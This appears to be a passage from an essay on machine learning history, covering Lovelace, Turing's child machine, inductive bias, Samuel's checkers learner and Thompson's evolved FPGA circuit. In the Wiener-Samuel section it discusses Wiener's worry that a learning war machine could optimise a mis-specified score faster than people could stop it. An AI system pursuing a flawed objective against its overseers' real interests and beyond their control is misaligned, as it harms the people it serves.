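# Can learning systems that are not explicitly programmed learn as people do?

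## The claim that machines only do what they are told, and what learning changes

In machine learning, people write a procedure for getting better at a task, and the procedure finds the rules of the task from data, from scores or by trial and error. People asked whether such systems could learn as humans do before any had been built. The discussion usually starts from the objection that a machine can do only what its makers put into it, so any skill it shows is really theirs.

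The objection combines the claim that the machine's skill came from its makers with the claim that whatever happened in the machine was nothing like a person learning. These claims need separate evidence, because a system might acquire a skill that nobody gave it and still need more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime.

### What Lovelace claimed

People who make this objection usually cite the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published a translation of a French paper by Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, and added long notes of her own. Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* describes a general-purpose calculating machine that would take its instructions from punched cards, as the Jacquard loom did. Babbage began designing the machine in 1834 but never completed it, according to Husbands's *Machine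 Intelligence*, a short history of the field. The notes are best known for a method of computing the Bernoulli numbers (a sequence of fractions that appears throughout mathematics), which many people regard as the first computer program. Historians still disagree over whether Babbage or Lovelace was the method's main author.

Near the start of her last note, Lovelace warned readers against "exaggerated ideas" of what the Engine could do. In the passage that later writers quote, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She added that it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths, and that its role was to make available what people already knew.

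Lovelace accepted that the Engine could produce new results. She thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical pitches in a form it could operate on. It could also work out a formula that nobody had worked out before, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. Her example was the Moon's motion. Astronomers had calculated some 295 coefficients for its disturbances. Fourteen of them differed in sign between calculations, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. The Engine, she thought, would eliminate errors of computation. She also allowed that people might invent arbitrary laws, run the machine on them and get numbers they would never have thought to look for, though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement.

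Lovelace did not credit the Engine with devising the method. In each of these examples, a person chose the operations and put them on cards. The opening of Menabrea's memoir, in Lovelace's English translation, makes the same distinction between the part of mathematics that follows precise and invariable laws, and so suits a mechanism, and the part that demands reasoning.

Readers have tended to take Lovelace's sentence as a stronger claim than the one she wrote. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computers, pointed this out in a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said her sentence tempts people to insert an "only", so that the machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, and he thought that version was false. A working machine does only what people order, but they need not know what their orders will lead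 to, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand germination. He granted that her words described very well how people used computers in 1951, when a mathematician planned each whole calculation in advance. The physicist Douglas Hartree had expressed a similar reservation in 1949. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) quotes Hartree as saying that Lovelace's remark did not rule out electronic equipment that could learn, and that whether anyone could build it was an open and exciting question.

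The stronger reading still appears in recent debates. Some researchers now use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, to look for themes in qualitative data. Nguyen and Welch objected in 2025 that such models "only replicate patterns". *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis* (2025) classes this objection as a Lovelace-type assumption.

### Two ways to make a spam filter

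Turing described ordinary programming in terms of the human "computers" of his day, clerks who calculated by fixed rules. To make a machine do a clerk's task, a programmer asks the clerk how it is done and translates the answer into a table of instructions. The result is an *imperative program*, in which the author writes out the steps or rules for doing the task. In a *learning system*, the author writes a procedure for changing behaviour in response to data or scores, and leaves the rules for the task to that procedure.

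A spam filter can be either. In the imperative version a programmer who has looked at a lot of junk mail writes rules: if the message contains the word "free" and comes from an unknown sender, block it. In the learning version people collect a few thousand messages and label each one as spam or not. They also choose the features for the filter to use. *Learning as search*, a set of university lecture notes, gives as an example a feature that is 1 if an email contains the word "free" and 0 if it does not. With features x₁ to x_d, a simple filter computes a score

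w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d

and blocks the message if the score is above some threshold. The weights w start at zero. Whenever the filter lets a spam message through, the learning procedure adds a little to the weight of every feature present in that message, and whenever the filter blocks a good message the procedure subtracts a little. After many passes through the labelled mail the weights settle, or at least the mistakes stop falling.

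The computer follows instructions in both filters, but the rule for spam came from a different place in each. In the learning version, people supplied the labelled mail, the features, the weighted sum, the correcting procedure and the aim of making few mistakes, but nobody supplied the weights. If somebody labels the same messages by a different principle, such as bills against personal letters, the same procedure will produce a different filter without any new code. The filter is still limited by the features people chose. If junk mailers start to write "fr33" and no feature registers that spelling, more labelled mail will not teach the filter to use it, and a person has to add the feature.

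### Turing's child machine

Turing's argument for learning began with an estimate of how long it would take to program a machine by hand to play his "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play it well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. He thought a quicker method desirable.

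Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, rather than trying to program an adult mind directly. He observed that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped the mechanism would be slight enough for people to program easily, and he assumed, as a first approximation, that the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

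He did not expect to get the child right at once. An experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, then try another design. He set this beside evolution:

| Turing's experiment | Evolution |
|---|---|
| The design of the child machine | Hereditary material |
| An alteration to the design | Mutation |
| The experimenter's verdict on the machine | Natural selection |

Education changes a single machine over its life, and it takes place within the search in the table, which runs across many machines. Turing expected this search to go faster than natural selection, since an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation that will cure it. This way of speeding up the search complicates the question of origin, because each time the experimenter diagnoses and repairs a fault, some of the experimenter's own understanding goes into the design.

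He proposed teaching the machine through rewards and punishments, which he defined without reference to feeling. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. Because these signals convey little, he also wanted a language in which the teacher could give orders. He favoured some randomness too. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and compared it to looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, then 52 and so on, or pick at random until one finds an answer (81 is the only one). The orderly method may have to go through a long stretch with no solutions. Random picking avoids that and needs no record of past attempts, though it may try the same number twice. He thought learning had many acceptable answers, so random search seemed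 to him the better choice.

Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be kept as simple as possible or given a complete system of logical inference from the start. He reported one experiment of his own, in which he taught a child machine "a few things" by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. The 1950 paper is a research proposal with almost no evidence that the research would work.

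### How can a machine's rules change?

In Turing's 1936 theory, a machine worked from a fixed table of instructions for each task. Gonçalves (2024) explains in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* that by 1950 Turing wanted a machine that could take on a new task by changing its own logical structure through experience. Turing saw that this might look like a contradiction, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever has happened to it before, which leaves no room for the rules to change.

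He answered that the complete rules do stay fixed. The rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". The spam filter has both kinds. One rule turns a message and the current weights into a verdict. Another turns the old weights, a message and its correct label into new weights:

w_new = U(w_old, message, label)

Neither rule ever changes. But the weights also form a rule for judging mail ("free" counts heavily, a known sender counts against), and that rule lasts only until the next correction. Turing suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States but didn't explain it. Presumably he meant that the Constitution fixes how legislators make and repeal statutes, while the statutes themselves change. The parallel is imperfect, since the Constitution also provides for its own amendment, but a program can do something similar. If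 a learning system revises its own correcting procedure, another procedure governs those revisions, and at some level the rules are fixed.

Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" could then apply to either the correcting or the finished filter. The learning filter's programmer knows how to order the correcting, but may be unable to say which words will end up with large weights, and could not have written the finished filter by hand. Turing thought this would be typical. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas someone running an ordinary calculation wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also replied to Lovelace that machines often took him by surprise, but this is a weaker point, since surprise may show only that a person did not think hard enough.

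### Why every learner needs a bias

Even an ideal learner must start with some assumptions, because it cannot take everything from its data. A simple counting argument proves that a learner with no assumptions could not predict anything it had not already seen.

In lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, learning is the problem of finding the definition of a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. (Learning to throw a ball counts: the function runs from the location of the target to the torques in the joints.) Take a very small function, one that gives yes or no for three yes/no inputs. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases, and since each case can have either answer, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Suppose that a learner has seen five of the eight cases, with no errors in the labels:

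| Contains "free" | Unknown sender | Attachment | Spam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | not seen |
| yes | no | yes | not seen |
| yes | yes | yes | not seen |

The five labels rule out all but 8 of the 256 functions, since each of the last three rows could still be "spam" or "not spam" (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). On each of those rows, four of the remaining functions give "spam" and four give "not spam", so a learner with no preference among the eight has no more reason to guess one than the other.

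More data does not solve this problem. After seven of the eight possible cases, two functions still fit, and they give different outputs for the eighth. In general, with n binary inputs and m distinct cases seen, 2^(2ⁿ − m) functions still fit, and for each unseen case, half of them output 0 and half output 1. With only six inputs, there are about 18 quintillion possible functions before any cases are seen.

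To get further, the learner has to favour some functions over others that fit the same data, and whatever makes it do so is its *inductive bias*. Suppose it considers only rules that join conditions with "and", such as "contains 'free' and has no attachment". Each rule can require an input to be yes, require it to be no, or ignore it, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules instead of 256. Two of the 27 fit the five messages: "contains 'free'", and "contains 'free' and has no attachment". Both let through the message in the sixth row, so the learner now has an answer there. They disagree on the last two rows. If the learner also prefers shorter rules, it chooses "contains 'free'" and blocks both messages.

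The answers can still be wrong. If the true rule were "contains 'free', or comes from an unknown sender with an attachment", it would fit all five labels, but the learner would never find it because the rule can't be written using only "and". A bias is an assumption about the world, and it may be wrong. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* makes the same point with an example in which the learner has seen five of 32 possible cases. It needs a bias to predict the unseen ones, and that bias comes from the choice of which hypotheses it may consider.

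The counting applies to people as much as to machines. A child who generalizes must prefer some generalizations to others, and sometimes the preference misleads. Turing's example was that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Turing's notebook therefore cannot be entirely blank, and its "rather little mechanism" has to include some inclination to guess one way rather than another. Finding something built into a system does not show that it did not really learn, since every learner has something built in. It matters more how much people built in and how closely they fitted it to the task. A preference for short rules, for example, helps with thousands of problems and so is much less tied to one task than a list of good chess openings.

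### Comparing a learning system with a person

The first step with any particular system is to separate what people supplied from what the system acquired. The supplied part includes the learning procedure, the form that solutions may take, the data, the goal or score, and any knowledge of the task that people wrote in. The acquired part is whatever the system has after learning that nobody wrote into it. Data makes the two parts hard to separate, because people can build a solution into the examples. In a 1951 lecture that Gonçalves quotes, Turing said it would be quite easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically built its structure up into a form somebody had intended beforehand. He called this "a gross form of cheating", hardly better than hiding a man inside the machine.

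Comparison with people then turns on four measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on the next.

*Skill* is how well the system performs once it has learned, and how it compares with human opponents depends on whether they are beginners or champions.

*Sample efficiency* is how little experience the learner needed to reach that level. This is the hardest of the four to measure fairly. An adult who picks up a new game in an evening already has years of other experience and a brain shaped by a long evolutionary history. Counting the adult's experience from birth rather than from the first move of the first game may change the verdict. If a machine searches through thousands of candidate solutions, its count has to include all of them, even the failures.

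*Transfer* is the use of what the system learned on one task to do a different or altered one. Turing noticed that people had a low opinion of machines partly because every machine they had seen served a narrow purpose and was useless for a "minutely different" one. He thought they were generalizing from a poor sample, since most of those machines had very little storage. *Breadth* is the range of tasks that a single system can do, which is easily confused with the range of tasks its learning procedure can be used for. The procedure that fits a spam filter might work equally well for sorting medical records or bank transactions. The fitted filter can still only sort mail, whereas a person who learns to recognize junk mail can still cook and read a map.

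Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field, but he did not know which field to start with. Many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. He also saw a case for giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English as adults teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He wanted people to try both approaches.

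## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute over what it showed

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, chose checkers (draughts in Britain) over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning, as he explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* in 1959. In 1952 he had written a version of his program that did not learn. He finished the first version that learned in 1955 and demonstrated it on television in February 1956.

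Programmers had to specify every method in minute detail, and Samuel hoped that computers that learned from experience would eventually make much of that work unnecessary. He considered a general-purpose learner, a randomly connected network of switches trained by reward and punishment, which would have been close to Turing's child machine. But the networks people could build at the time were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. He instead wrote a highly organized program that could learn only certain things, and accepted that each new application would need reprogramming.

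### How the program chose a move

The program played what Samuel called a fairly interesting game even without learning. It looked ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own next moves. No computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game, so the program stopped after a few moves and scored the resulting positions. Samuel measured this depth in *ply*, each a move by one side. The program usually looked at least three ply ahead and went further when a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading. He usually limited it to about 30 seconds a move.

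The score was a weighted sum of the same kind as the spam filter's:

score = piece advantage + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + …

Samuel called this the scoring polynomial. Each term t compares the two sides on one feature of the position, such as mobility (roughly, how many squares a side can move to), and each coefficient c sets how much that feature counts. Piece advantage compares the two sides' material, valuing kings and ordinary pieces in a ratio of three to two.

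The program chose its moves using a procedure called *minimax*, which assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A allows replies leading to positions that score +20 and −7, and move B allows replies leading to +4 and +3. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth −7 and B with the reply worth +3, so the program should play B, even though A could lead to the highest score. The +3 then becomes the *backed-up score* of the current position. In a deeper search, the program repeated this at every level, working backwards from the furthest positions. Both of Samuel's learning methods relied on backed-up scores.

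### Learning by storing positions

Samuel's first method, rote learning, was mostly memorization. The program saved positions from its games along with their backed-up scores. When a later search reached a saved position, the program used the stored score, which let it look further ahead. If every search goes three ply deep, a stored score already reflects three ply of search, so a new search that ends on a stored position covers six ply. The program then stores the six-ply score for later searches to build on.

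Several early attempts failed because nothing in the program favoured a quick win over a slow one. With two kings against one, almost every line of play can still lead to a win. Once the program had stored enough of these positions, a move that wasted time scored as well as one that made progress. Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score a little each time the program backed it up by one ply, so that a near win was worth more than a distant one. He called this a sense of direction. He also made the program forget stored positions that grew too old. A position's age rose as play went on and halved whenever the program used the position.

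For these tests, Samuel set a fixed scoring method himself, with four terms, after trying different versions on recorded games by masters. The program then played itself and many people, including several masters, and saved about 53,000 positions. It learned to play very good openings and to recognize most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He estimated that a significantly better middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions. That would take a lot of computer time, but he thought it would still be less than a master probably spends becoming proficient. This comparison favors the program, because a better middle game would still leave it well short of playing like a master.

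### Learning how to score a position

To play the middle game well, the program had to evaluate positions it had never encountered. Samuel therefore wrote a second method that changed the scoring polynomial, which he called learning by generalization. He gave the program a list of 38 terms in addition to piece advantage. It used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve.

In self-play, the program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring after its moves, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring for the next game. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After a number of black marks, usually three, the program set the coefficient of Alpha's leading term to zero. Samuel wanted a drastic change because Alpha could get stuck with a scoring rule that no small change would improve.

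The hard part was deciding whether a score had been right. The result of the game comes too late to judge each move, and the only other measure available was the scoring polynomial that Samuel was trying to improve. He got round this by relying on look-ahead. A score that takes several more moves into account is usually better than one calculated from the position alone, even if both come from the same crude polynomial. Alpha therefore saved the score of each position it had played from, and at its next turn it compared that with the backed-up score of the new position:

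delta = backed-up score now − score saved at the previous turn

If delta is positive, the earlier position's score was probably too low. Terms that counted in the position's favour should have had more weight, and terms that counted against it less. If delta is negative, the opposite holds, unless Alpha chose a bad move.

Alpha did not change the coefficients directly. For each term it kept a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that tracked how well the sign of the term's contribution matched the sign of delta. The update amounts to

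C_new = C_old + (s − C_old)/N

where s is +1 if the signs matched and −1 if they did not. N began at 16 and rose in steps to 256, so each new move counted for less as experience built up. The term with the largest correlation got a fixed maximum coefficient. If its correlation was at least n times but less than n + 1 times another term's, its coefficient was 2ⁿ times as large.

A simplified position with invented numbers shows one update. The two sides have equal material, only two terms are active, and the maximum coefficient is 8.

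| | Mobility | Control of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the term | +1 | −2 |
| Coefficient before | 8 | 2 |
| Contribution to the score | +8 | −4 |
| Correlation before | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sign matches delta? | yes | no |
| Correlation after | 0.4375 | 0.125 |
| Coefficient after | 8 | 1 |

The position scores 8 − 4 = +4. At Alpha's next turn the backed-up score is +10, so delta is +6. Mobility contributed positively, so its correlation rises to 0.40 + (1 − 0.40)/16 = 0.4375. Control of the centre contributed negatively, so its correlation falls to 0.20 + (−1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.125. Mobility's correlation was twice that of centre control, so its coefficient was 2² = 4 times as large. Its correlation is now 3.5 times as large, so its coefficient is 2³ = 8 times as large. The new coefficients would score the same position 8 − 2 = +6, which is closer to the +10 that Alpha found by playing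 on and looking ahead.

If a term's correlation became negative, the program reversed the term's sign. After each move, it also marked the active term with the lowest correlation. Once a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top.

### How well the program learned

Samuel began the first series of 28 games with an arbitrary choice of 16 terms, all with equal weight. He reported the results in groups of seven games:

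| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes of leading term observed | Samuel's account of the play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | 14 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | 8 | Steadily better, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | 8 | Fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable" |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Approaching a "better-than-average player" |

Alpha lost most of its last seven games even though it was playing its best. Beta had been copying Alpha's scoring after Alpha's wins, so Beta had improved too, and Alpha's record against it is a poor measure of strength. The changes in the leading term are more informative. At least 20 different terms ranked first at some point, and two returned to first place with their signs reversed. Samuel concluded that the program learned surprisingly fast but erratically.

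Samuel traced some of the trouble to specific faults. When the opponent blundered, delta became positive, which Alpha wrongly counted as evidence that its own position had been good. New terms could also dominate the scoring after only a few moves. And Alpha often credited a spectacular move to the position just before it instead of to the quiet moves that had made it possible. Samuel made the updates more cautious when delta was positive, introduced new terms a quarter as often, and let small changes in score accumulate over several moves before correcting for them. In the first 28 games of a second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and its coefficients were much steadier. Samuel warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha for some of the tests.

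The two learning methods produced different strengths. The program that stored positions played good openings. The program that learned how to score positions never learned to play conventionally, and its openings were usually weak, but it soon played the middle game well. After 28 games it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

Samuel's best-known claim is that a computer can learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, after only 8 or 10 hours of play. He gave no record of games between himself and the program, and in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) he described himself as not a very good player. But the claim bears on where the program's skill came from, since a program that beats its author has not just copied how its author plays.

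The 8 to 10 hours of play amount to only about 14 to 18 games, since a game in the first series averaged 68 moves, or 34 minutes at 30 seconds a move. A person could play that many in a week, but would not examine thousands of positions before a move, as the program had time to do. The 8 to 10 hours also exclude Samuel's design work. He had already discarded several schemes that ignored the usual checkers concepts and some less successful versions of the generalization method, and he picked the starting terms for the second series from the results of the first.

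By 1967 Samuel had moved to Stanford University and made several improvements to the program, including alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. In the earlier example, if the program has already calculated that move B guarantees +3 and then finds a reply to A worth −7, it can skip the other replies to A. Samuel calculated that with eight possible moves at each turn and an ideal search order, looking ten ply ahead would involve about 66,000 positions and take five minutes, compared with about a billion positions and more than 1,000 hours without pruning. Real savings were smaller. Pruning improved play by allowing deeper searches, but the program had not learned the technique. Samuel remarked that people had done the learning needed to improve the pruning, and that nobody had found a practical way to give that job to the computer.

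He also changed how the program learned. The weighted sum treated each term separately, except for some terms that he had built by combining others. He replaced it with "signature tables", which scored whole combinations of terms, and he improved how the program learned from recorded games. The program now played much better but could not outplay the best people. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his games against it by mail and drew one hurried game across the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, later beat it on two occasions.

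### What Samuel supplied

Samuel wrote the rules of checkers into the program, along with the look-ahead, minimax, the form of the scoring polynomial and the learning procedure. He deliberately gave it no standard openings or other advice on how to play. He set the goal through the sign he gave to piece advantage. If he reversed that sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and learning could only make it better at giving them away. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that defined the task, and the program could not alter it.

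This fixed term, piece advantage, also kept the learning procedure from reaching a useless solution. The procedure adjusts the scoring to bring a position's score closer to the score a few moves later, and a term that never changes makes the two agree perfectly. Samuel's example was a program that counts the squares on the board, which would give every position the same score, regardless of who was winning. Because piece advantage had to stay in the sum, the program could not settle on a constant score.

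The 38 terms contained much more knowledge of checkers. One, called exposure, counts pieces with an empty square on each side along a diagonal. Many terms were loosely related to ideas that experts use, though Samuel found a few more or less by accident. He could not program some of the experts' ideas because he could not define them. In 1967 he wrote that he had consulted some of the world's best players and that they generally could not put their knowledge into words.

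Samuel knew that a critic might want the program to invent its own terms, and he wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory way to make it do so. In 1967 he listed this first among the program's defects and reported no progress on it. He also wrote that the generalization method learned quickly at first and then levelled off, because the list of terms was inadequate. The spam filter's fixed features limited it in the same way. (Researchers later evolved a checkers player without expert terms, which appears below with the other board games.)

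The program acquired a way of judging positions that Samuel had not written and did not know. It used 16 terms from a list of 38, and there are about 22 billion ways to make that choice, even before setting signs and weights. After 42 games in the second series, the largest coefficient belonged to a term that combined mobility with control of the centre, and the second largest to one that counted kings in the centre. Samuel had put both terms on the list, but the program gave them the largest coefficients through play. The skill was narrow, because Samuel had designed the program to learn only checkers and it had no way to use what it had learned on another game.

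Samuel's 1959 paper does not contain the definition of machine learning often credited to it, learning "without being explicitly programmed". The nearest passage is about eliminating much of the "detailed programming effort", so if Samuel did give the definition, he gave it somewhere else. It would also describe his program only loosely, because he explicitly programmed both the basic playing routine, which took about 1,100 instructions, and the generalization routines, which took another 650. The program itself chose which terms to use from his list and set their signs and weights.

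### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, he used checkers machines as evidence against the belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. He rejected this belief entirely, arguing that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

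Wiener credited IBM with the checkers machines but did not name Samuel. He wrote that they could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and preparation, about twice Samuel's figure. He accepted that the list of factors a machine could consider might be rigid, but people who had played against these machines found them original in their tactics and in how they weighted the factors. He described a machine that pauses to work out which weights would best fit its won games as opposed to its lost ones, whereas Samuel's program learned mainly from comparing scores during play.

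Samuel replied in *Science* that September, defending a view that his own program might seem to refute. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* gives the sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the middle. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

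Samuel's program illustrates the argument. It learned to favour control of the centre, although Samuel had not specified how much the centre was worth, because that control tended to go with rising scores. Rising scores were worth having because he had given piece advantage a positive sign. If he had reversed the sign, the program would have learned preferences suited to losing pieces. Each step from the goal to the preference followed a rule he had written. Adding another level of learning would not change this, because somebody would have to write the rules for that level too. Samuel wrote that anyone who still thought the machine had originated something must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

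Samuel and Wiener disagreed about what counts as putting something into a program, not about what had happened inside this one. Samuel himself wrote that the correct signs and weights were unknown when learning began. Wiener was concerned with what designers can foresee and control. Samuel counted whatever followed from the programmer's rules as put in, whether or not the programmer could have worked it out. By that definition, a program could beat every player in the world without producing anything that had not been put in. His claim is therefore very hard to refute, but it does little to show whether the skill came from him or from the program's experience. It is more convincing about goals, because the program could not change the one he gave it.

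His last step is also open to challenge, because some people think human learning is mechanical in the relevant sense. For them, the argument no longer distinguishes people from machines. One checkers program cannot settle whether the argument holds for learning systems in general.

Samuel's point about the will also does not address much of what worried Wiener. Wiener feared that machines would pursue exactly the purpose people had given them, but act too fast for people to understand and stop them in time. He imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". It would not need a will of its own to do this, just as a checkers program does not need one to get steadily better at losing when piece advantage has the wrong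 sign.

Samuel had not changed his mind when he reviewed an older, calmer paper by Wiener (Samuel, 1981). He quoted Wiener's judgement that the dangers of machines came from no independent will but were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this was still right, and called Wiener's later fears an almost paranoid obsession. But a war machine with a badly chosen score would also embody human shortcomings, so on this point Wiener's 1960 view was closer to Samuel's than either of them acknowledged.

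## A genetic algorithm designs an electronic circuit

Samuel wrote his program's 38 terms himself because nobody had found a way for a program to invent its own. A *genetic algorithm* can work without such a list. People decide how to write candidate solutions as strings of symbols and supply a *fitness function*, a rule that scores each candidate. The program then breeds new candidates from the ones that score well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding, in which people mate the fastest horses in the hope of faster foals.

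*What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* (Toffoli, 2000) traces the method to John Holland, an American computer scientist who argued at the start of the 1970s that the mechanisms of biological evolution were general enough to shape artificial systems too. In 1975 Holland extended the standard picture of genetics to such systems. In that picture, chromosomes mutate and exchange pieces, and a single number, the count of offspring, represents the organism's whole life. In a genetic algorithm, the fitness function supplies that number, and the rest of the program can run without any information about what the strings represent.

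### Breeding strings of ones and zeros

Suppose each candidate is a string of eight bits and its fitness is the number of ones in it, so the best string is 11111111. The program starts with a population of random strings and scores them all. It then picks parents at random, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be chosen, a step called *selection*.

In *crossover*, the program cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the ends. Here the cut falls after the fourth bit:

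| | First half | Second half | Whole string | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1101 | 0010 | 11010010 | 4 |
| Parent B | 0011 | 1101 | 00111101 | 5 |
| Child 1 | 1101 | 1101 | 11011101 | 6 |
| Child 2 | 0011 | 0010 | 00110010 | 3 |

Child 1 scores higher than either parent because it has the better half of each, and Child 2 has the two worse halves. The children have nine ones between them, as the parents do, so crossover has only moved the ones around. Ones become more common over time because selection gives strings like Child 1 more offspring.

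*Mutation* flips each bit with a small probability. Without it, if every string in the population had a 0 in the seventh place, crossing them could never produce a 1 there. Once a string is fairly good, most mutations make it worse. Six of Child 1's eight bits are already ones, so a random flip is three times as likely to lower its score as to raise it. Selection removes many of the worsened strings in the next round, or *generation*.

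Counting ones is an unusually easy problem, because each bit adds to the score separately. In most real problems, the effect of one bit depends on many others, so joining halves of two good parents may produce something useless.

### A chip without a clock

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes using a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small cells that people can rewire by loading new bits into its memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid. For each cell, 18 bits set which simple logical function it computed and how it passed signals to and from its four neighbours, so a string of 1,800 bits described one circuit.

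The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both were square waves, which switch abruptly between high and low voltage. The output should stay at +5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial for a circuit with a clock, a regular signal for timing the input, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. One cycle lasts a millisecond for the lower tone and a tenth of a millisecond for the higher, roughly 100,000 times as long as the few nanoseconds a signal takes to cross a cell. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

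Thompson began with 50 random strings. To make each new generation, the program copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 others. The best string had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. The chance of crossover was 0.7, and each new string had an average of 2.7 mutations among its 1,800 bits.

To score a string, the program loaded it into the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an instrument added up the output voltage over each burst. If A₁ is the average reading for the 1 kHz bursts and A₁₀ the average for the 10 kHz bursts, the score was

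fitness = ½ × |k₁A₁ − k₂A₁₀|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could use the high output for either tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1 per cent, but the difference was essential. A circuit that passes its input straight to its output does nothing useful and should score zero. With equal constants, slight measurement errors gave such circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson chose the constants to cancel these errors. Earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had failed because they did not reward small improvements.

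No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all. The best one in each later generation changed as follows:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Steady +5 volts for both tones |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very odd waveforms |
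| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from infrequent spikes |
| About 4,100 | Correct, with the last spikes gone |

Thompson kept the program running, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. Retellings differ on how many generations the experiment needed, partly because they stop counting at different points. Five thousand generations of 50 strings required about 250,000 tests of five seconds each. The experiment took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

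### How the circuit kept time

Groups of transistors in each cell amplify so strongly that their output normally goes fully on or fully off. Digital designers follow rules that let them treat these outputs as ones and zeros and ignore the voltages in between. Thompson did not impose those rules. The evolved circuit had many feedback paths, through which a cell's output could affect the cell itself, and it behaved as a continuously changing electrical system. Its only time reference was the natural behaviour of its components, such as their resistance and signal delay.

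Engineers who later probed the circuit found that it responded to the length of each high pulse in the input and settled on the right output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. They could not detect any activity in the gates during the pulse. They suspected that charge was slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the chip, but could not confirm it. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked.

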